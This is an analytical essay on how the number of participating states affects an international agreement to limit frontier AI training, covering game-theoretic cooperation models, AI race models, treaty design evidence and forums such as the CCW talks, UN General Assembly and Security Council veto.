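This is less encouraging for AI because A compares itself with everybody in the example, while American officials mostly compare the United States with China. If China's gain is the only one these officials worry about, adding Canada and Japan won't reassure them. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most important.

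Other scholars doubted the general result. Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, 1993). Mosher argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003) that states care about percentage gains, and that the number of states grows mainly when an existing one breaks up. Under those assumptions, concern about relative gains often persists as the number of states grows. The first assumption could apply to AI, but the second doesn't fit a treaty that adds members, because no state breaks up when another joins.

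### A small group or a wide one

Koremenos and colleagues combined several of these ideas into conjectures about how states design institutions, including three about membership. Contributors to their project then checked the conjectures against eight case studies, on subjects including trade, NATO and prisoners of war. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) summarised the results.

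| Conjecture | Result in the case studies |
|---|---|
| The stronger the temptation to cheat, the more restricted the membership | Contradicted in all three cases that addressed it |
| The less certain states are about what others want, the more restricted the membership | Supported in both cases that addressed it |
| The sharper the conflict over who gains, the wider the membership | Supported in two cases, and with qualifications in a third |

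The third conjecture relies partly on Snidal's result about relative gains and partly on trade-offs. If one state gets less than its partner in one part of a large agreement, a third state can make up the difference in another part.

States rarely expel anyone from an agreement, which weakens the first conjecture. It seemed reasonable because cheating is harder to deter in a large group and a club can threaten to expel cheats. But exclusion also makes no sense when the excluded state causes the harm. In the project's own example, the Dutch would gain nothing by keeping Germany out of an agreement about chemicals that German factories dump upstream. Excluding a state able to build dangerous AI makes no sense for the same reason. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but they support choosing members by the damage they could do from outside the agreement.

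The second conjecture is about using entry requirements to learn what a state wants. The World Trade Organization requires new members to change their trade laws, and a government that means to break the rules may not think that worthwhile. An AI agreement could similarly require a state to declare its chips and admit inspectors before it joins. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states unwilling to give up nuclear weapons have generally stayed out of the non-proliferation treaty instead of signing and cheating. Iraq, Libya and North Korea did sign and cheat, so its entry requirements were too weak to screen out every cheater. Strict entry rules can also reassure outsiders. Andrew Kydd's study for the project found that NATO's enlargement weakened trust between the alliance and Russia, but that its demanding entry criteria reduced the damage by showing that NATO would not admit every state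 that wanted to join.

A limit on frontier AI would involve strong temptations to cheat, uncertain intentions and a serious conflict over who gains. Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that the first two problems favour a small group and the third a large one. Since membership alone can't solve problems that call for groups of different sizes, they suggest using membership to address one and a wider range of issues to address the other. For AI, this would mean starting with the necessary states and settling disputes over gains through payments and linked issues, without adding members just to balance the deal.

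### Whether demanding treaties drive states away

Scholars have often assumed that a treaty cannot both ask a lot of its members and attract many of them. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They compared how many ratifications agreements with and without particular features had received by 2006, allowing for how long each had been open.

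| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Help for all members | 79% more |
| Help for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Specific targets discouraged countries from ratifying, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Treaties that offered help to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications, by far the largest effect. Some of that difference may reflect which treaties include help, because negotiators are most likely to offer it when they already need poorer countries to join. Treaties on shared global goods had 45% fewer ratifications, which is consistent with countries being tempted to free-ride on others' efforts.

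The finding on monitoring may not carry over to AI. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had monitoring, and they could not rule out that most of the provisions were too weak to concern governments. AI inspectors would want to know what a country's most valuable computers were doing, and a government could refuse to disclose that even if it had ratified a treaty requiring an annual pollution report.

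The study also covers only finished treaties. Negotiators may have dropped their toughest demands to reach agreement, and talks that collapsed left no treaty to count. Bernauer and colleagues accept that depth and participation may conflict during negotiations. Their results are better evidence that assistance attracts members than that strict terms don't deter them.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, notes that the few comparisons across treaties have found little support for the supposed conflict between deep commitments and wide membership. It connects this with Gilligan's (2004) argument that the conflict should disappear if members can accept different levels of obligation. An AI agreement could vary some obligations, with chip suppliers reporting sales and host countries admitting inspectors. But every country would need the same ceiling on training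 compute, because developers could otherwise move to wherever it was highest.

The number of ratifications is also a poor measure of a treaty's success when particular states must take part. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had 109 ratifications in the data, well above the 64 that Bernauer and colleagues' model predicted from the treaty's design. But the United States, the largest emitter when governments negotiated the protocol, never ratified it.

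## Why agreement is harder to keep with more parties

No court can force a state to stop training an AI model, so the parties to an agreement have to make cheating unattractive to one another. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) gives three reasons why this becomes harder as the number of parties grows.

With more parties, it is harder for each government to work out which others matter, what they want and how they will react. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to do this to avoid a nuclear war. Oye contrasts that with 1914, when several governments faced a far more complicated version of the problem and went to war.

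A larger group is also more likely to include a state that will break the agreement. That state's leaders may care little about the future, or its government may be too weak at home to notice cheating and respond to it. Some violations would be unintentional. Malaysia, for example, has struggled to find out who buys advanced chips on its territory.

Finally, with more states, it becomes harder to punish one without hurting the rest. If two prisoners stay silent and one later confesses, the other can retaliate by confessing next time. Oye extends the example to twenty prisoners, where any single confession convicts them all. A prisoner who retaliates then also punishes the eighteen who stayed silent, and they may start confessing too.

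The same thing could happen with AI. If Britain secretly trained a banned model and the United States resumed its own training in response, every other party would face a new American model as well as the British one. Cutting off Britain's chip supply would be a more selective punishment. Oye recommends collective enforcement for this reason, along with clear rules about what counts as cheating. His example is CoCom, the committee through which NATO members and Japan agreed on a list of goods to keep from the Soviet Union. But he points out that a single supplier can defeat an embargo, so a threat to withhold chips depends on the cooperation of the states that make them.

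### How patient the parties must be

A state that cheats usually gains at once and loses later, when the others find out. Game theorists describe how much a state cares about the later loss with a discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. A state with a factor of 0.9 values next period's benefits at 90% of today's, and a state with a factor of 0 ignores the future.

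Suppose each of n states can contribute one unit of effort per period, and each unit produces a total return of M, shared equally among all n states. If M is 1.5 and there are two states, a state that contributes gets back only 0.75 from its own unit, so it would rather let the other contribute. But if both contribute, each gets back 1.5 for the one unit it put in.

Now suppose the states agree to contribute until somebody cheats, and never again after that. A state that keeps the agreement gains M − 1 in every period. A state that cheats pays nothing and receives M(n − 1)/n from the others' contributions, but only once. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is worth (M − 1)/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least as much as cheating if

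δ ≥ (n − M) ÷ ((n − 1)M)

The middle column of the table uses this formula with M = 1.5. In the last column, each unit of effort gives every state 0.75, however many states there are.

| Number of states | Discount factor needed, total return of 1.5 shared | Discount factor needed, return of 0.75 to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

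When the states share a fixed total, a state that cheats gives up less of the return on its own contribution as the group grows. It gains 0.25 by cheating in a group of two and 0.85 in a group of ten, while the cooperation it loses is worth 0.5 a period in both cases. When the return to each state is fixed, cheating always gains 0.25, but the lost cooperation is worth 0.5 a period with two states and 6.5 with ten. Agreement therefore becomes harder to keep because each state's share shrinks, and adding members does not have this effect by itself.

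A halt resembles the last column more than the middle one, because protection from an uncontrollable AI does not shrink when more countries share it. A promise to divide a fixed supply of chips or money would resemble the middle column.

The length of a period also matters, because it is how long a state can cheat before the others respond. Faster inspections shorten it, which can make up for a government's impatience. A government that values next year at 95% of this year has a discount factor of 0.95 if inspectors catch cheating within a year. If they take ten years, the factor falls to 0.60, which is too low for the group of ten in the middle column.

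All of this assumes that the other parties can still punish a government that cheats. A government that expected to control a superintelligence, and to be beyond anyone's reach once it had one, would have no reason to fear punishment. The other parties would have to catch it before it finished building the system.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

The calculation also assumes that states would permanently stop cooperating after one violation. Barrett doubts this, because they would all do better to forgive the violator and resume cooperating. He therefore looked for agreements that would hold even if the parties could renegotiate after a violation.

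His best candidate is a milder punishment called Getting-Even. A state that cheats must contribute alone for as long as it cheated, while the others rest, and then everyone resumes contributing. The others will carry out this punishment only if they gain more by resting than by resuming at once. With a fixed return of 0.75, each of them gets 0.75 while resting. Resuming would give each state 0.5 in a group of two, 1.25 in a group of three and 6.5 in a group of ten, so the threat is believable only between two states. If the states share a total return of 1.5 instead, it is believable among up to three.

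This reverses the encouraging result in the last column of the table. A large group gains so much from cooperating that its members won't want to suspend cooperation to punish one state. Barrett proves that no other punishment of this sort can sustain full cooperation in a larger group if the punishers can renegotiate.

A threat to resume AI development has the same weakness. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that might secretly continue. In one version, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race a follower that had broken the agreement, so the threat does not deter the follower. It becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. The probabilities come from an illustrative scenario, but the problem would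 arise wherever leaders thought racing was dangerous enough to agree to a pause. They would need punishments other than racing, such as denying chips or imposing trade penalties.

### How many states would stay in

States can also avoid the burdens of an agreement by never joining it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that agreements which nobody can enforce from outside achieve little when many countries share a resource. His later paper covers the simplest case, in which contributing always costs a country the same amount and each contribution gives every country the same benefit. The stable number of members is then the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by that benefit, however many countries exist.

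In Barrett's example, any of five countries can contribute at a cost of 4 to itself, and each contribution gives every country a benefit of 3. Members gain from contributing only if there are more than 1.33 of them (4 divided by 3), so two countries join. Each member receives 6 from the two contributions and pays 4, for a gain of 2. The three outsiders each receive 6 and pay nothing. An outsider that joined would gain only 5, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop contributing and both would get nothing. Each country would gain 11 if all five contributed, but no stable agreement achieves this.

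Even if there were a hundred countries, only two would join. A large membership is stable only when a contribution costs the country making it far more than it benefits any one country. For instance, a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1 to each country would keep 150 countries together, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concludes that voluntary agreements work worst where cooperation would do the most good.

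For AI, this result applies best to shared costs such as safety research or the inspectors' budget, because each government would like the others to pay and the work can continue if some do not. In a halt on dangerous training, any state able to build the banned model could end everyone's protection by leaving. Each such state is in the same position as the two members in Barrett's example, who stay because the agreement would collapse without them. Several of these states could all stay in the agreement if each preferred the halt to a race. A state that could not build or supply anything dangerous might still avoid paying, but that would not end the halt.

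Other economists have questioned whether stable groups are always small. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus that they are small came from examples with particular mathematical forms. Barrett's model also has members do whatever is best for the group as a whole. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, show that a group can be large if its members cooperate only partly. Governments could cooperate partly on AI incident reporting by sharing some of what they know. A partial limit on training is riskier, because a limit loose enough to attract everyone might let someone train a dangerous model.

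### Group size in the laboratory

People do not always behave as these models predict. In *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994), Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams put students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each student divided tokens between a private account and a group account that paid every member, whether or not they had contributed.

In an experiment with students, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10 when a token in the group account paid each member 30% of its private value. When it paid 75%, group size made no clear difference. This supports the idea that size itself does not destroy cooperation if each person's return stays the same. But the students had no rivals to fear and could not win a permanent advantage by holding back, so the experiment applies better to funding safety research than to stopping a race.

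Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a situation closer to a shared catastrophe in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to twenty chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. If the group contributed too few, every player lost €15. The players could propose a target and make pledges beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

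In one version of the game, players knew their group needed 150 chips, and most groups contributed enough. In another, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely, and groups usually gave far too little. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce contributions nearly as much.

With a known threshold, a player who held back could be the one to cause the loss. When the threshold was unknown, each extra chip in the range where it might lie reduced the chance of loss by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the player who paid for the chip and €1.50 to the group as a whole. Once players had used up their cheap chips, the next one cost €1, so each player had a reason to let someone else pay for it.

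Nobody knows how much training compute would produce an uncontrollable AI, so governments are in the second situation. A treaty can set an exact legal limit, but a government may still think going slightly over it would add little danger. Research that narrowed the range of dangerous compute could therefore help keep an agreement together, even if it did not directly make AI safer. However, ten students playing for small sums without inspectors are a poor model for governments.

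### False alarms and slow answers

Inspectors will sometimes accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose each state has a 2% chance of being falsely accused in any year. The chance of at least one false accusation is then 4% a year with two states and 33% with twenty. Over ten years, those chances rise to 33% and 98%. If a single false accusation ended the agreement, it would last an average of about 25 years with two states and three years with twenty.

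The 2% figure is invented, since no AI agreement has yet had inspectors. The comparison also assumes independent mistakes, although a faulty monitoring device might produce several false alarms at once. Still, inspecting more states will produce more mistakes, so a large agreement needs a way to survive them. If a second inspection cleared nine out of ten falsely accused states, the yearly chance that at least one of twenty states remained falsely accused would fall back to about 4%.

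Second inspections take time, however, and Gan shows why there may be little of it. In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both countries pause. If the follower resumed immediately while the leader stayed paused, it would need twelve months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, because both countries would have kept adding chips.

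The two countries then need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the drawbacks of monitoring outweigh the benefits of the agreement for them. In the example, this happens after about 19 months. It would happen after only 11 months if the leader needed two months to respond to a violation, or if there were a second inspection that took two months.

The exact dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and his model leaves out false alarms and repeated renewals of the agreement. The model also includes only two countries, but it suggests which additional countries would be hardest to monitor. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in Gan's main example. France is much further behind in hardware, so its membership should shorten the available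 time much less. Monitoring costs could still rise as countries joined, and in Gan's example, doubling those costs prevents an agreement from the start.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. If the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, as they argue, inspections only have to give each state enough confidence that the others will hold back. In their numerical example, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too.

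The confidence each state needs in the others' compliance is very low at first, but it rises quickly with more states. If a single state racing ahead would spoil the benefit of restraint for everyone, each of ten states would have to believe that every other state was at least 78% likely to comply. With twenty states, that figure rises to at least 89%. Even if nobody wants to cheat, a larger group needs better inspections to reassure its members.

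### What a breakdown would lead to

If an agreement fails, the former parties may race, and the number of competitors could affect how dangerous the race becomes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first models of such a race. Each of n teams has a randomly drawn level of AI-building skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

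The risk teams take also depends on their enmity, meaning how much a team would mind a rival's success, and on how much skill varies between teams, compared with the most a team can gain by abandoning safety altogether. At the highest enmity in the model, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster at that level, calculated from the paper's formulas.

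| What each team knows | Skill and risk-taking matter equally: 2 teams | 5 teams | Skill matters ten times as much: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters most and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only unskilled teams take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be unskilled when there are more teams.

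Knowing more about the other teams can also increase the danger, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Inspections have to show that states are complying, but they could make a later race worse if they also revealed how close the states were to one another. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting whether a state had broken a limit without publishing what each laboratory can do. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

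Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modeled competition between AI firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and found that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching human-level AI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. A government could reason the same way if it thought that others would not stop.

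*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI companies in which the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The 75% figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change means more than the levels. The model also divides the same total danger among the companies, however many there are. If each new company instead adds danger of its own, companies do not always go faster as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

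The two models differ on what happens if one competitor slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect its rivals to slow down too, if they believe its commitment. Gan finds that the response depends on the number of companies and the size of the prize for winning. With two companies, the rival always slows down a little in response to a small cut. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each company would have without it, and with five, more than fifteen times. Otherwise they speed up. Setting an example is therefore less likely to work with more competitors, and a common rule becomes more important.

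These are models of companies competing for a commercial prize. States also have armies and alliances and can sabotage one another's projects, so the percentages do not apply to them. The number of companies could still matter to an agreement between states, because a government that signs for its country usually has several developers to control. The United States and China could reduce the number of racing teams by binding their own companies to a common limit, without adding another state to the agreement.

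## Choosing the forum and the voting rule

Governments already discuss AI in many forums, which differ in who may attend and in how many of those present must agree.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Legal force | United States, China and Russia | Main chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Whoever the host invites | Each state signs or declines | None | United States and China attend; Britain did not invite Russia in 2023 | Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan |
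| Military AI summits (REAIM) | Whoever the host invites | Each state signs or declines | None | United States and China attend; the first host left out Russia | Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan |
| Council of Europe AI convention | European states and others that join | Mostly consensus | Binding on its parties | United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified; China and Russia are outside | Japan, and the Netherlands through the EU |
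| UN Global Dialogue | 193 | Chairs write a summary | None | All may attend | All but Taiwan |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Experts write reports | None | No state has a seat | No state has a seat |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | More than 25 states | Set by its founding agreement | No limits on AI models so far | China and Russia | Probably none outside China |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 | Consensus | Binding protocols for states that accept them | All | All but Taiwan |
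| UN General Assembly | 193 | Majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Recommendations | All | All but Taiwan |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Nine votes and no veto | Can bind every UN member | All, each with a veto | Only when elected, and never Taiwan |

None of these forums has all three of the United States, China and Taiwan as members. Only the Security Council can bind a state that has not agreed.

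### Summits, conventions and rival clubs

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. No state has a veto at these meetings, because the others can sign a text without it. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, which about sixty countries accepted. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

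The summits on military AI have lost the support of the United States and China. Both endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the next text, in Seoul in 2024. Both declined in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, when only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security. Governments could describe much of their frontier AI as national security work, so the convention would be a poor place for a limit on training. The Council expelled Russia in 2022, and China did not take part in the negotiations.

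The World AI Cooperation Organization has the opposite problem because it includes China and Russia but not the United States. An American president who opposes global rules on AI is unlikely to join a body that China promotes. The UN Global Dialogue has a wider membership than either but no mandate to negotiate.

The host of a summit can exclude a state that is likely to block an agreement without amending a treaty or winning a vote. Britain faced criticism at home for inviting China to Bletchley, but it could make that choice alone. But the excluded state is not bound by what the others sign, and it may put its effort into a rival forum. The guest list also changes with the host, so a state that matters to an agreement may attend one year and not the next. A summit is therefore a good place to start an agreement on research or incident reporting, while a limit on frontier training would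 need a more permanent membership.

### Taiwan makes the chips but has no UN seat

Taiwan is excluded for diplomatic reasons unrelated to its importance to AI. The General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Taiwan has had no seat since. Most UN treaties are open only to states, and the UN officials who receive ratifications follow the Assembly's view of which governments represent states, so they would not accept a ratification from Taipei. Summit hosts who want China to attend also leave Taiwan out.

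Diplomats have found several ways around this. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to the Asia-Pacific economic group APEC as "Chinese Taipei". The commission that manages tuna in the western Pacific admits it as a "fishing entity". Taiwan accepts the same duties there as the member states and takes part in decisions. China is a member of all three bodies. An AI treaty could follow the fisheries example and admit "chip-producing economies".

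Nuclear inspections in Taiwan offer another precedent. Taiwan ratified the non-proliferation treaty before it lost its UN seat, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still inspects its reactors under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States. A similar arrangement could let inspectors into TSMC's factories and have them report to the AI treaty's technical body. China would have to accept the reports without treating them as recognition of Taiwan as a state, but in return it would learn where the chips were going.

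An arrangement like this should be permanent. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. If inspectors' access to the world's main source of AI processors depended on a yearly invitation, the next dispute over Taiwan's status could end that access.

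A forum with the right members can still be useless if one of them has a veto and uses it. The World Trade Organization includes the United States, China, Russia and all the main chip suppliers, but it normally decides by consensus. The United States has used this rule to block appointments to the organization's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

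Governments tested the consensus rule on AI weapons at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The convention's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. Human Rights Watch (2024) blames the lack of progress mainly on the consensus rule and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it. The previous review conference, in December 2021, also failed after Russian and American opposition, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

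This time, supporters of a treaty had an agreed text to start from. In early September, a group of government experts had agreed by consensus on elements that an instrument might contain, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the text, which includes a definition of the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the parties negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

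Estimates of state support depend on how support is defined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference the campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The larger number overstates firm support for a treaty because it includes states that were only open to talks.

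Russia first used its veto on procedure. In the week before the conference, two smaller meetings under the same convention ended without adopting their agendas, because Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak. Its target was the European Union, which has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia wanted to let observers speak only at the end of the day and to let any party stop them if they became political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions, so the two countries were not working together on procedure.

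Russia again blocked the agenda when the conference opened (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates got around the veto by meeting informally, but this shut out observers, including the EU (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). Russia had also forced the convention's annual meeting into informal sessions in November 2024 (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). Stop Killer Robots complained that switching to informal sessions at an earlier expert meeting also ended recording and live streaming.

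Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. A month earlier, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened over the week:

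| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
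| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Other delegates suspected a bluff but could not be sure. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries wanting rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

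The timing of the changes helps show which state was responsible for each. The text had already lost its promise of a binding protocol by 2:00 on Saturday, after pressure from both the United States and Russia. Only Russia reportedly objected to the words removed in the next ninety minutes. Without Russia, the parties might have agreed to "negotiate" an instrument, but probably not a binding one. At separate UN talks on military AI, Russia's representative was also "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

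The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, announced the deal. Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the parties will decide later whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*) and had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

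The Swiss foreign ministry nevertheless called the mandate "a significant step forward", in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Earlier mandates give that view some support. In 2021 the parties told their experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and they have now asked for an instrument. This progress took five years, and Russia or the United States can still veto the result in 2028.

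Under a two-thirds rule, the binding mandate might have passed on Tuesday. The 98 states in the campaign's count would be 77% of the convention's 128 parties if all 98 were parties and voted in favour. Because of the consensus rule, the willing states could not adopt their own protocol within the convention, but no voting rule could have made the main military powers, such as Russia and the United States, join it.

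### General Assembly votes on AI

In the General Assembly, the same objectors are outvoted. Governments vote on each disarmament resolution twice, first in the First Committee and a few weeks later in the full Assembly. Every UN member can take part both times, but some delegations miss one. Reports often give one result without identifying the vote.

| Resolution | First Committee, for and against | Full Assembly, for and against |
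|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 to 5 | 152 to 4 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161 to 3 | 166 to 3 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115 to 8 | 118 to 9 |

Support for action on autonomous weapons rose by 14 votes in the full Assembly between 2023 and 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, but fell by three in the committee. The five votes gained between the two stages in 2024 came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, according to the same article. The committee later voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and 163 states voted in favour in October 2026. Support has therefore been high and roughly flat, and differences of a few votes are not evidence of a trend.

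The states that object have changed more than the vote totals. In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed the resolution, and China was among the eight that abstained, Computer Weekly reports. The United States was in neither group, but by 2025 it was voting against, and that change mattered more to the Geneva talks than any change in the number of supporters. Japan abstained in 2025 on the resolution about AI in nuclear command because it wanted to balance the opportunities and risks of AI, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

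These resolutions are recommendations, so Russia and the United States can ignore them after losing the vote. A majority can do more when the work needs only the UN's own staff and money. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, and the panel published its findings in July. A majority could set up a scientific body or call a treaty conference in the same way, but it could not send inspectors into an American data centre.

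### The veto on punishment

Many arms control treaties rely on the Security Council to deal with serious violations. The Council can impose sanctions on a state or authorise the use of force, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto its decisions, including sanctions against themselves. The three countries with the strongest models of their own, the United States, China and France, all have a veto. The Council could therefore punish South Korea or the United Arab Emirates for an illegal training run, but not the states most likely to carry one out.

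Permanent members also protect other states. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022, after it tested more long-range missiles. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions, and the panel closed a month later. A permanent member could end an AI inspectorate the same way if the Council had to renew its mandate regularly.

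Governments argued over this veto in the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

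The plan was based on a State Department study, but Baruch added the condition that violators would face swift punishment and that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The reasoning was that a state that could veto its own punishment might sign the treaty and then build bombs without penalty.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Every state would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any it had within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay. Ten of the commission's twelve members, most of them friendly to the United States, approved the American approach at the end of December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb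 in August 1949.

Dean Acheson, who had overseen the State Department study, thought the condition on the veto was a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to confront it, possibly by war, whatever the voting rule. Baruch thought a treaty without certain punishment would give people false confidence. Acheson's argument seems stronger for great powers and Baruch's for other states, since the Council can vote for sanctions that do real harm to a state unable to resist them.

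The veto was probably only one reason the plan failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet diplomats also objected to inspections and to foreign ownership of their atomic industry. They had little reason to trust the order of its steps either, since the United States would have kept its bombs while inspectors learned where Soviet uranium was. China could raise a similar objection to any AI agreement that opened its data centres to inspectors before limiting the American lead.

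In 1946 the United States wanted to abolish the UN veto for atomic violations. It had little to fear from this because it could expect to win most UN votes. It now often loses votes on AI, so today it would be among the first to insist on a veto.

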